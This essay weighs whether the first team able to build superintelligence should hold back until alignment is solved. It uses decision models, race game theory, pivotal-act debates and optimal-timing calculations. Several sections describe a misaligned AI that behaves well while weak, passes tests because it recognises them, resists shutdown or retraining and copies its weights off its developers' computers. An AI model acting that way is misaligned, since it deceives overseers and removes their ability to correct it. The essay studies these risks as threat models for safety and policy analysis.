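# Should the first team able to build superintelligence hold back until alignment is solved, and would later teams do the same?

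## The choice facing the first team

Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, but several companies are trying, and one of them, or perhaps a state, will presumably be able to do it first. Suppose that this first team knows how to build the system but not how to make it safe, and that its rivals are some months behind. The team can build and run the system anyway, or wait.

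The first team would be able to build superintelligence but not to align it, which means getting it to reliably pursue what its developers intend, even when they can no longer check or correct it. Developers can get by without that last part while they can still read a model's output, spot the errors and retrain it, but they may not be able to do this with a system that outthinks them. A team refrains when it could build or run a system and chooses not to for the sake of safety. A company that holds a model back because it is short of chips is not refraining in this sense. The team's lead is the time between when it reaches an ability and when the next team does.

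### Why running the system might be irreversible

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, proposes regulating AI roughly as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each powerful model, and the government could block or reverse its release if it fell short. The proposal builds on the fact that manufacturers can recall most products. Regulators can ground an aircraft, for example, because it stays where its operators park it.

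A superintelligent system might escape its developers' control. According to the argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made widely known in *Superintelligence* (2014), training leaves the system with goals that differ somewhat from the intended ones. Almost any goal becomes harder to achieve after a shutdown or a retraining, so a system clever enough to realise this has a reason to prevent both. While it is too weak to succeed, its best course is to behave well, so developers can learn little from good behaviour in tests. Once it is strong enough, it can copy itself onto computers that they do not control, and after that nobody may be able to switch it off. Bostrom called this change in behaviour a "treacherous turn".

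One can doubt each step of the argument. Training might produce systems with no stable goals of their own, or the misbehaviour might begin while the system is still clumsy enough for its developers to catch it. But the first team cannot settle these doubts by running the system, since it might be unable to undo that decision.

### What "solved" could mean

People who think the team should wait until alignment is solved can mean different things by "solved". On the strictest reading, the team needs a mathematical proof that the system will do what its developers intend. Engineers can prove that small, critical pieces of software meet an exact specification, but nobody has an exact specification of what people intend. A modern AI system also has no design that anyone could check line by line, because it consists of billions of numbers (its weights) that a training process has adjusted. A team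 that waits for a proof may therefore never get one.

A less demanding standard is a safety case that outsiders accept. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses this in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He thinks that a company taking a meaningful risk of killing everyone should have to produce a case at least as detailed as those required for nuclear power and commercial flight, and that the law should forbid it to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear standards. He says this is vastly more than AI companies have to do now. Outside approval helps because a team about to win has a strong incentive to find its own argument convincing. But the outsiders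 must come to understand the system nearly as well as its makers do before the team loses its lead.

Or the team might judge the risk low enough to go ahead. Amodei (2026) seems to have something like this in mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but that the right choices can make them very small. However, a team that would refuse to run a 10% risk of catastrophe if it had no competitors may talk itself into accepting 50% if it expects a rival to go ahead at 60%. The standard would then depend on what rivals do, whereas the validity of a proof does not.

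According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, partly because even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control.

### Four things a team can hold back from

"Waiting" is also vaguer than it sounds, because a team can hold back at several points.

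The first team can hold back by not training the system at all. That leaves nothing to run and nothing for a spy to steal, but the team also can't study the system it is worried about. It can train the system but run only the tests it considers safe, so that its staff never give the system their code or experiments. It can use the system for ordinary work, including work on alignment, but not to build its successor. Or it can use the system internally for any purpose, including building its successor, but not release it to customers or the public.

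Developers already treat these as separate decisions. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had held back to some degree on all four. It had postponed one training run. It had also added a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* describes.

Withholding a model's release prevents misuse by customers but does very little to prevent loss of control. The model is still running on the developer's own computers, close to the developer's security systems and to the code that will train the next model. A system trying to copy its own weights or tamper with its successor would be better placed there than in a chat with a customer. Outsiders may mistake an unreleased model for a contained one because release is the part they can see.

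Withholding a model from release need not slow the team down, either, because the team can still use it for research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models behind the speed-up were ones that Anthropic had not released, and three of them had finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had made one jump and otherwise kept its old pace, a reading that no longer works once the internal models are included. A law that let a government block releases would not stop a team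 from using unreleased models to speed up its research unless the law also covered internal use.

### Two questions, and why they are linked

Should the first team wait? And if it did, would the later teams wait too?

Whether the first team should wait depends partly on what later teams would do, because waiting leaves the danger to whoever builds next. If all the later teams also hold back, everyone has more time for safety research. If the second team goes ahead after six months, the first team has gained six months for safety work (Carlsmith calls spending them this way "burning a lead") and has passed the decision to people who may be less careful. The second team then faces the same choice with respect to the third, and so on. The more teams there are, the harder it is to keep them all waiting. If five teams each had an independent 80% chance of waiting, the chance that all five would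 wait is only about one in three.

The simplest version of the race makes three assumptions: the fastest team wins most of the prize, safety work slows a team down, and a catastrophe harms everyone, including the team that caused it and the teams that held back. Under the first two assumptions alone, every team would go as fast as it could. The third makes the decision hard, because a team gains nothing by winning if its system then kills its own people.

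How much a team gains by finishing first depends on whether its lead is permanent. Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to achieve world domination and prevent any rival from catching up. He argued that whether the first team would get one depends largely on how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. A lead of a few months is plenty if that takes days or weeks, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably make the transition at around the same time. A team that expects such an advantage has more reason to hurry, since a rival could shut it out permanently, and since a team that succeeded safely could stop everyone else from building something unsafe. It also has more reason to wait, because an unaligned system might gain the advantage instead of the team.

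Carlsmith gives a numerical example with two rival countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of a world order that your side leads. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and otherwise the world order ends up somewhere between the two.

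If the rival is going to rush, the first team has a strong case for rushing too, because being first both lowers the risk of extinction and leads to a surviving world that the team likes better. If the rival is going to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and the only benefit is a world order the team prefers if anyone survives.

If extinction is worth 0 and the order led by your own side is worth 1, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × *m*, where *m* is the value of the in-between order. Holding back is therefore better whenever *m* is above 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If *m* is exactly halfway between the values of your side's order and the rival's, rushing is better only if you value the rival's order at less than a ninth of your own.

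The probabilities are invented, and different ones would give different answers. But with the same values and the same estimates of the risk, a country should rush in one case and wait in the other only because it expects its rival to act differently. The rival may also estimate the risk differently. Carlsmith notes that a player who thinks the risk isn't real may rush whatever anyone else does. On the same scale, rushing is worth 1 to that player, which is more than any shared order is worth.

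### Why the question is now practical

AI systems now do a substantial part of the work of building AI systems. That brings recursive self-improvement closer, where AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). In November, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about that. People still direct the work. According to The Straits Times, Amodei wrote on 30 November that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention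 and understanding, but that they could become able to in the near future. At 1.9 times the old pace, a team covers in six months what used to take it almost a year. The same lead in months can therefore mean a much bigger gap in ability, and there is less time to decide what to do with it.

These figures are hard to verify. The 1.9 comes from Anthropic's own version of a benchmark index. Staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but METR gathered that estimate from informal Slack polls and interviews, and it is hard to reconcile with a research pace that has not quite doubled. Either people overestimate how much AI helps them or something else limits the pace. Outsiders cannot easily find out which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish,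 an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his reply, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carried, he defended them by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the evidence also means that rivals and regulators will have trouble telling how large any developer's lead is.

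### What the evidence can show

Nobody has yet been in the first team's position, so all the evidence is indirect. Arguments and formal models can show which choice follows from a team's payoffs, beliefs and lead over its rivals, and which assumption the result depends on, but they cannot show that real teams have those payoffs. In experiments, researchers can observe how people act after someone else holds back, but usually the stakes are small and the participants are not people who will ever run an AI company. In historical cases with real stakes, states and scientists gave up things they could have built, although few of those things promised a permanent advantage over everyone else.

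The closest evidence is how AI developers have behaved, but it concerns weaker systems, and withholding a release is poor evidence that a company would also forgo using the system internally. Stated intentions address the actual decision, but they are easy to announce. Measurements of how far apart the teams are help estimate how many months a first team would have. Whether it could rely on the other teams during those months depends partly on verification, which means checking from outside whether a team is keeping to a limit it has accepted.

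## How long a team with no rivals should wait

A first team with no rivals can work on safety without being overtaken, but it still has a reason not to wait forever. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day. An aligned superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them, and perhaps ageing too. If so, each year of delay means tens of millions of deaths that could have been prevented. It might also help prevent nuclear wars and engineered pandemics.

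The team should therefore keep waiting as long as the risk removed by another year outweighs the losses from the delay. This simple rule has some surprising consequences.

### A worked example

Say that launching the system today (running it at full scale) carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that safety research removes about 18% of the remaining risk each year. After *t* years the risk is

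p(t) = 0.20 × e^(−0.2t)

Meanwhile about 0.7% of people die each year. The chance that someone alive today lives until the launch and then survives it is

e^(−0.007t) × (1 − p(t))

In the first year the risk falls by 3.6 percentage points and 0.7% of people die, so waiting is clearly worth it. In the tenth year the risk falls by only 0.6 points, which is slightly less than the loss from deaths. The gain and the loss are equal when 0.2 × p = 0.007 × (1 − p), where p is the remaining risk. This gives p = 0.007/0.207, or about 3.4%. The risk falls to that level after about 8.9 years.

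Waiting that long gives a person a 91% chance of surviving, compared with 80% if the team launches at once. Waiting 5 or 15 years would give about 89%, so the team loses little if it gets the date wrong by a few years.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 8.9 years | 3.4% |
| Safety work half as fast | 11.2 years | 6.5% |
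| Safety work a quarter as fast | 9.8 years | 12.3% |
| Safety work a tenth as fast | None | 20% |
| Safety work stalls after three years | 3 years | 11% |
| Only threats to humanity's survival count (0.1% a year) | 18.5 years | 0.5% |

As safety work gets slower, the team should wait longer, but only up to a point. If the risk falls by less than about 2.8% of its value a year, waiting loses more lives than it saves, so the team should not wait at all. The difficulty of alignment then becomes a reason to hurry, perverse as that seems, because the example counts only people alive today, who will all die anyway if the team never launches.

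The stalled case matters because safety researchers may run out of things to learn from existing systems, and further waiting would then have drawbacks and no benefit. The team could train a slightly stronger system, study it under tight restrictions and see whether progress resumes, instead of launching at 11% or waiting pointlessly. This test carries some risk too, though presumably less than a full launch.

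The last row includes future generations. People not yet born lose everything if humanity dies out, but very little if superintelligence arrives ten years later. The main danger of waiting is then that something else might destroy humanity first. The table's figure comes from Carlsmith's estimate that this risk is roughly 0.1% a year. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes more generally that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and tends to increase it if not. Synthetic biology could raise the other risks during the wait, which would reduce how long the team should hold back.

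### Bostrom's case for a short pause

Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch their death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching now raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 40 years or so. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the risk would have to be below 33%.

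He then lets the team choose when to launch, using essentially the formula from the worked example. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. The best wait is longest when safety progress is fairly slow, because fast progress makes the risk low soon and very slow progress reduces it too little to justify waiting.

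These answers depend heavily on the other assumptions. In the case with the eight-month wait, if people care 3% less about each successive year, the best wait rises to 2.6 years, because the centuries after a launch count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the team should launch immediately. If people also dislike gambling with their lifespans, to about the degree found in health economics, the best wait is 1.1 years.

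Bostrom argues that a pause should come after the system is built. Until then, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what will carry over. After that, they can examine the system directly, test it in restricted settings and use it to help with the research. He expects this to bring rapid progress at first, then diminishing returns. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, at 25% for the next year, at 5% for the five years after that, and at 2% from then on. The best pause is then 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

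All of those pauses end exactly when one of the assumed phases ends. His conclusion that the pause should last months or a few years therefore depends largely on his guess about how long the burst of progress will last. If researchers kept making rapid progress for a decade, the same calculation could recommend a much longer pause.

Bostrom summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly, then go slowly before using it fully. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, a mathematician, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading fits the first half of the slogan, since in many of Bostrom's scenarios it would be best to reach the capability years earlier than expected. But the first team already has the capability, and in Bostrom's model that team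 should usually pause.

He also lists ways pauses can go wrong, several of which apply even without rivals. If a team pauses too early and nothing seems to come of it, people may be less willing to pause later, when it would help. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, the eventual jump in capability may be larger and more dangerous than steady progress would have been.

### Jones's limit on acceptable risk

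In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster economic growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of ending humanity. A year of life in the United States is currently worth about six times a person's annual consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer, and they should stop using the AI once it exceeds ten, the ratio of growth to risk.

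How long they should use the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as they get richer. With a 1% annual risk of extinction, they should use it for 40 years if well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that every doubling adds the same amount. They would become 55 times richer, at a one-in-three risk of extinction over the whole period. If the benefit shrinks faster, in the way many economists assume (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), they should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, they should never start in either case.

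Jones's second model has a single risk at launch, as in the worked example. With the same coefficient of 2, 10% annual growth justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption raises the limit only to 7.1%, since people who are already comfortable gain little from more money. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%, because longer lives directly compensate for the risk of dying in a way that wealth does not. So a team that expects superintelligence mainly to make people richer should accept far less risk than one that expects it to cure ageing.

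If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the team gives future lives more weight. If AI also halves the death rate, giving them more weight raises the acceptable risk above 90% in one of Jones's examples, because all the later generations live longer too. Jones compares launching now with never launching, so this doesn't show that a team that cares about the future should launch at 90% risk. A team that can wait might get the same longer lives later at a much lower risk. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and that his calculation applies from then on. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the model to calculate the best pause, but Houlden later reported an error in the code behind those results. With the corrected code, a pause is best in some cases.

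### Whose lives count, and who knows the risk

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an online forum, one reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Carlsmith calls ignoring future people "a morally glaring omission". Bostrom replies that he doesn't claim this is the right moral view overall. He treats it as one part of a more complicated view and has left the analysis of future generations for later. Another reader defended his focus by pointing out that most people mainly care about their living family and friends.

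Even people alive today may not want what Bostrom's models imply. Carlsmith observes that if the models were right about people's interests, people should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, but hardly anyone is. Parents also want their children to live, though Bostrom replies that people love their parents too, which is a reason to launch sooner. No single date suits everyone, because a 90-year-old with heart disease has much more to gain from an early launch than a healthy teenager does. Bostrom compares the launch to surgery, which a patient chooses for himself, but the first team would be choosing for eight billion people.

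Jones also acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is much worse, so they should accept less risk than he calculates.

Carlsmith also thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high. An average of 40 remaining years implies that 2.5% of people die each year. The actual figure is about 0.75%, because most people alive today are young enough that few of them will die in the next ten years. For a wait of that length, the lower figure seems more accurate. Bostrom's rate would shorten the best wait in the worked example from 8.9 years to 3.1, and the team would launch at a risk of almost 11%.

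Nobody can measure the risk. Jones says his values are "completely made up", yet raising the risk from 1% to 2% a year changes the result from 40 years of use to none. Binder (2021) found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but considered any such number very speculative.

In the worked example, the best wait would be 5.4 years if the starting risk were 10% and 12.4 years if it were 40%, so a fourfold disagreement about the danger moves the launch by only seven years. Uncertainty about the speed of safety progress is a bigger problem, because a team that wrongly thinks its research is working may wait for nothing or launch too soon.

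So the team can't get a date from these calculations, but they show that it needs to estimate how much another year of safety work would reduce the risk. Carlsmith thinks a reduction of somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year would justify further delay, depending on whose lives count. He expects research to produce that reduction for at least a few years, and he guesses that a well-coordinated world would wait several years.

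### "Solved" or "safe enough"

If "solved" means that no risk remains, the team in the worked example never launches, because the risk keeps shrinking without reaching zero. If it means a risk of one in 10,000, the team waits 38 years. A standard this strict can be worse for people alive today than no standard at all. In the example, about 23% of the people alive at the start die during the wait, and a person's overall chance of surviving is 77%, compared with 80% if the team had launched at once.

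The same standard looks much better if the goal is humanity's survival. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting 38 years gives humanity a 96% chance of surviving, compared with 98% for the best possible wait and 80% for an immediate launch. Someone who cares mainly about future generations can therefore demand near-certainty and give up only about two percentage points.

The team might never know whether it had met such a standard. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that its system is dangerous, and it has a test that catches nine out of ten dangerous systems and never fails a safe one. If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2.4%. Passing a second, independent test would lower that to about 0.25%. But a system that passed the first test because it recognised that it was being tested would probably pass the second for the same reason, and the chance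 would stay near 2.4% however many such tests the team ran. To lower it further, the team would need a different kind of evidence, such as a reading of the system's goals from its weights.

Carlsmith opposes waiting for a formal proof or near-universal agreement, even in an idealised world, because those standards ignore what is lost by delaying. He would rather the team make a series of decisions, meeting a standard before it moves to each more capable system, than take one long pause that ends when somebody declares the problem solved.

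The team could launch once the risk is low enough that more waiting would do more harm than good, rather than hold back until alignment is solved. In the worked example this threshold is 3.4%, and it would be lower if future generations counted. (OpenAI has proposed limits of a different kind, on what a system can do.) A threshold lets the team respond to evidence. In another of Bostrom's models, the team tests its system repeatedly, launching early if the tests go well and waiting longer if they don't. This works slightly better than any date fixed in advance. The improvement is small partly because he assumes the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

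Someone still has to estimate the risk, and a team eager to launch may estimate it too low. The team could rely on outside judges and also set the threshold before it has the system.

A team with no rivals would also need some protection against waiting too long. Bostrom compares this mistake to that of a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps deciding to do it in a minute. Competitors would probably end that kind of delay, but a team without any could postpone the launch year after year, with a plausible reason each time.

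## What changes when other teams are close behind

Competitors prevent that kind of delay. They also limit what the first team can achieve by waiting, because a team whose rivals are six months behind controls only its own launch date.

### Yudkowsky's time limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence for over twenty years, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that humanity can't just decide not to build it. The necessary chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, so progressively weaker groups become able to build the same system. He guesses that two years after the first actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they only delay the point when a weaker one goes ahead. Preventing that would require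 stopping all progress in both hardware and software worldwide.

Carlsmith roughly calculates how long other groups would take to catch up with a paused leader, using an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the leader's computing power would take a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth would take about four and a half. The halving time is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months), and a pause would probably also slow improvements in algorithms, since fewer people would be working on them with fewer chips. He thinks a large coalition of countries that controlled the chips could probably keep anyone from running a world-ending system for at least a few years, but he is much less hopeful about decades.

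So Yudkowsky seems right that restraint by the strongest teams works only for a limited time, but that time could still be very valuable. In the previous section's example, safety work would reduce the risk from 20% to about 13% in a little over two years and to about 8% in four and a half.

### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky concluded in 2022 that whoever first had a sufficiently powerful AI system would have to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He calls this a "pivotal act". His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to indicate how powerful the system would have to be. He argues that a system that is safe because it is weak wouldn't be enough, since a sponge is also safe, but building one doesn't stop a rival from destroying the world six months later.

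Having other teams close behind doesn't give a team that can't align its system a reason to run it at once. A system strong enough to shut down every other project is also strong enough to kill everyone if it has the wrong goals, so using it for such a "pivotal act" requires the alignment the team lacks. Yudkowsky would accept a system that carried out the act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought developers were not on course to achieve even that.

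Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objects to the first team attacking its rivals' hardware, even if the team can align its own system. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he agrees that AI technology could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build something unsafe. But he argues that this doesn't make an attack necessary. Long before the team could carry one out, it will probably have developed other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who hadn't believed in them. Those outsiders can then help regulate everyone.

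Critch also thinks that merely planning a pivotal act is harmful. A company planning one would have to hire people willing to sabotage others, and those people might come to distrust one another. Rivals would hear of the plan from departing staff, fear for their property and even their safety, and race harder. If the company got a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

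He doesn't mind if humanity develops ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, as long as AI companies aren't the ones planning it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a follow-up from June 2022, he suggests that many states and companies could each build part of a protective system. His example combines a much more secure internet with a network of devices that would use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI.

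Yudkowsky replied that this sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because it is vaguer. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. Another reader complained that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and thought the real disagreement was about whether anyone could persuade bodies like the UN to care.

The first team can't safely carry out a pivotal act, but it can show governments what its system does in restricted tests. This may not be enough, but the team has no better plan.

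### What Yudkowsky and Soares argue now

Yudkowsky now looks to governments too. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The Decoder's article of the same name reports their claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. On the book's website, they answer no to the question *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* They write that it makes no difference who wins, because an AI doesn't absorb the values of whoever is closest to it.

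Another page on the site, *Aligned to whom?*, describes superintelligence as "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp". Yudkowsky and Soares advise world leaders to settle whether to rush before they discuss what to do with a safe superintelligence, because people who think of it as a prize will race for it. According to a summary by Askwho Casts AI, a podcast that reads articles aloud, Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026) calls for a global treaty restricting the specialised hardware behind frontier AI, because shutting down any single company would not change the overall course. The time limit is the same as in 2022, but he now relies on a treaty instead of the pivotal act.

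### Run now, burn the lead or drop out

Without a treaty, the first team has three options. It can run the system now. It can use up its lead and run the system only when a rival is about to catch up. Or it can drop out, which means stopping even though others will overtake it.

Carlsmith points out that a cautious team can use its lead for safety work without anyone else's agreement. But the lead may be short if every team is racing, including those that race to gain time for safety work. A team that drops out of the race doesn't face this time limit, but the remaining teams are as dangerous as before. It can still do safety research and share it freely, although it will no longer have the most advanced systems to study.

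Suppose the first team estimates the risk of human extinction like this:

| What happens | Risk |
|---|---|
| The first team runs its system now | 20% |
| The first team runs it at the end of its lead | 15% |
| A rival runs its system first | 40% |
| Everyone waits | 5% |

Suppose also that the first team to run a superintelligent system ends the race, either because the system kills everyone or because the team uses it to stop all the others.

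Burning the lead is then better than running now, as long as the team knows how long its lead is. If it overestimates the lead, a rival may run first. If the chance of that is above 20%, running immediately is better, because a 20% chance of facing a 40% risk instead of 15% already cancels the five points gained by burning the lead.

If the team drops out, the risk depends on *q*, the chance that all the others wait:

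risk = 0.40 − 0.35*q*

This is lower than 20% if *q* is above about 57%, and lower than 15% if *q* is above about 71%. So dropping out beats running now at the first figure and burning the lead only at the second. If the later teams decide independently, each of them has to be more reliable than that:

| Number of later teams | Chance each must wait, to beat running now | Chance each must wait, to beat burning the lead |
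|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 71% |
| 2 | 76% | 85% |
| 5 | 89% | 93% |
| 10 | 95% | 97% |
| 20 | 97% | 98% |

If Yudkowsky is right that more and more groups will be able to build the system, the first team moves down this table the longer it waits. But the later teams' decisions may not be independent. If one government could order all five later teams to stop, *q* would be the chance that it did so, and 57% would be enough.

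The same calculation works for any set of estimates. Dropping out beats running if

*q* > (rival's risk − own risk) / (rival's risk − risk if everyone waits)

The first team's decision depends mostly on how much safer it is than its rivals. If its own risk were 35% instead of 20%, it should drop out whenever *q*, the chance that the others will wait, was above 14%. If it is no safer than they are, any chance that they will wait is enough. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this last case, because they think every team would kill everyone. The first team may also be able to lower a rival's risk by giving away its research. If that cut the risk from 40% to 30%, dropping out would beat running now at a *q* of 40%.

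Each team has to judge its own safety. Six teams might each believe that they would run a 20% risk and that each of the other five would run a 40% risk. At most one of them can be right, but all six have a reason to go first. They may also care who ends up in charge, as in Carlsmith's two-country example, which makes dropping out even harder.

### If the first system doesn't end the race

Now suppose that the first team's system, even if safe, doesn't stop anyone else, and that a single rival is certain to run its own. The chance of surviving both systems is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, compared with 60% if the first team drops out. Running first now adds a 20% risk without removing the rival's 40% risk.

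If a rival is certain to run its system, running now is therefore better than dropping out only if it has more than a 37.5% chance of ending the race. If the first team waits until the end of its lead to run, that threshold falls to about 26%. With five such rivals and nothing to stop them, humanity would have about an 8% chance of surviving if the first team dropped out and 6% if it ran its system too. The first team's choice then makes little difference unless it can change what the others do.

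These figures are probably too pessimistic because they treat the risks as independent. If alignment is easier than people feared, it is likely to be easier for everyone, so the first team's success would be evidence that the next system will be aligned too.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* gives reasons to doubt that the first team would end the race, even if the team can control its system. If capabilities grow fairly slowly, the system won't be able to melt the world's chips with tiny robots, so it would have to sabotage other projects by hacking them and then keep watch for new ones. This could fail or even provoke a nuclear war, and the people in charge might be too afraid to try it. If the team doesn't stop the other projects, more and more groups will have systems that can improve themselves, and whoever attacks first will probably win.

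One reader saw a contradiction in this, because if the first attack wins, a pivotal act would have worked. The author replied that a pivotal act might work but be so bloody that decent people would put it off, leaving the worst actor to move first. That seems plausible, and it offers the first team little reassurance, since its good intentions would make it hesitate.

A commenter on Critch's post suggested a less violent possibility, in which a safe system could protect people without shutting down the others, for example by producing vaccines against engineered viruses, deterring attacks or helping rivals reach agreements. In the example, if this lowered the rival's risk from 40% to less than 25%, running now would be better than dropping out even though the rival went ahead. But the commenter admitted that careful projects may grow more slowly than careless ones because safety takes time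 and money, in which case the safe system might not stay ahead long enough to protect anyone.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

People at AI companies often say that stopping is pointless because somebody else will build the system instead. According to *A frontier AI company should shut down*, at least three companies have said that they might prefer to slow down but that others would continue. Anthropic has made a milder version of this argument. In a report described by Fudan University, the company proposes a coordinated slowdown and says that a pause by one laboratory alone would accomplish much less.

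The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one of his cases, a scientist takes a job developing chemical or biological weapons. He thinks the research shouldn't happen but says, correctly, that someone equally capable will do it if he refuses. Glover accepted that if the outcome would be the same, a person who judges acts by their consequences has no reason to refuse. But he thought people were too quick to assume that it would be the same.

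One mistake is to ignore small effects. In Glover's best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice what any one bandit took, yet all the villagers go hungry. Glover concluded that harms too small to notice still count. So a team that shortens everyone's deadline by a few weeks can't dismiss that effect as too small to matter.

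A refusal may also influence others. *A frontier AI company should shut down* imagines a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars announcing that it is closing because its product could end the human race. Governments would presumably notice, though the author admits that this probably wouldn't lead to regulation or a joint slowdown. A reader replied that only OpenAI or Anthropic could make such an announcement convincingly, and that most people would see any other company as a loss-making business with an elaborate excuse. This affects the calculation because *q* is the chance that the others wait *after* the first team has publicly stopped, which may be quite different from the chance beforehand.

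Suppose, though, that the team is sure it will have no influence. In 1973, Bernard Williams described a similar case, in which George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he declines, someone more enthusiastic will take it. Adding up the consequences suggests that George should accept, but Williams objected that this ignores George's special responsibility for his own actions. Carlsmith lists a similar motive for dropping out: a team may decide that it must not be the one to destroy humanity, even if someone else then does.

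I would not be easy to dismiss that motive in George's case, where refusing costs the world little.

Dropping out does much more harm when the first team does it. If a rival is certain to go ahead at a 40% risk, a first team that could have gone ahead at 20% avoids imposing the risk itself by dropping out, but doubles the risk for everyone else.

Derek Parfit replied to the excuse differently in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither made a difference, but both acted wrongly, because together they killed him. By the same reasoning, six teams all ready to run a dangerous system can't each excuse themselves by pointing to the other five. This explains what is wrong with the group's behaviour, but not what one team should do when it can't change the rest. Under the usual consequentialist test, an act is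 right if no alternative has better consequences, so every team could pass while the group brings about a disaster. Baum (2025), in *Doing Wrong with Others*, proposes a multi-agent form of consequentialism for such cases.

The excuse also treats the other teams' decisions as fixed, even though each team is the "someone else" in the other teams' reasoning. If they all go ahead because they expect the others to, their predictions come true only because they all acted on them.

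### Choosing for everyone in the same position

Carlsmith also mentions another reason for dropping out. A team might do what it hopes everyone in its position would do, even if it doesn't expect them to. In the example, if every team's policy is to run as soon as it can, the first one runs and the risk is 20%. The risk is 15% if every team's policy is to burn its lead and 5% if they all wait, so anyone choosing one policy for all six teams would choose waiting.

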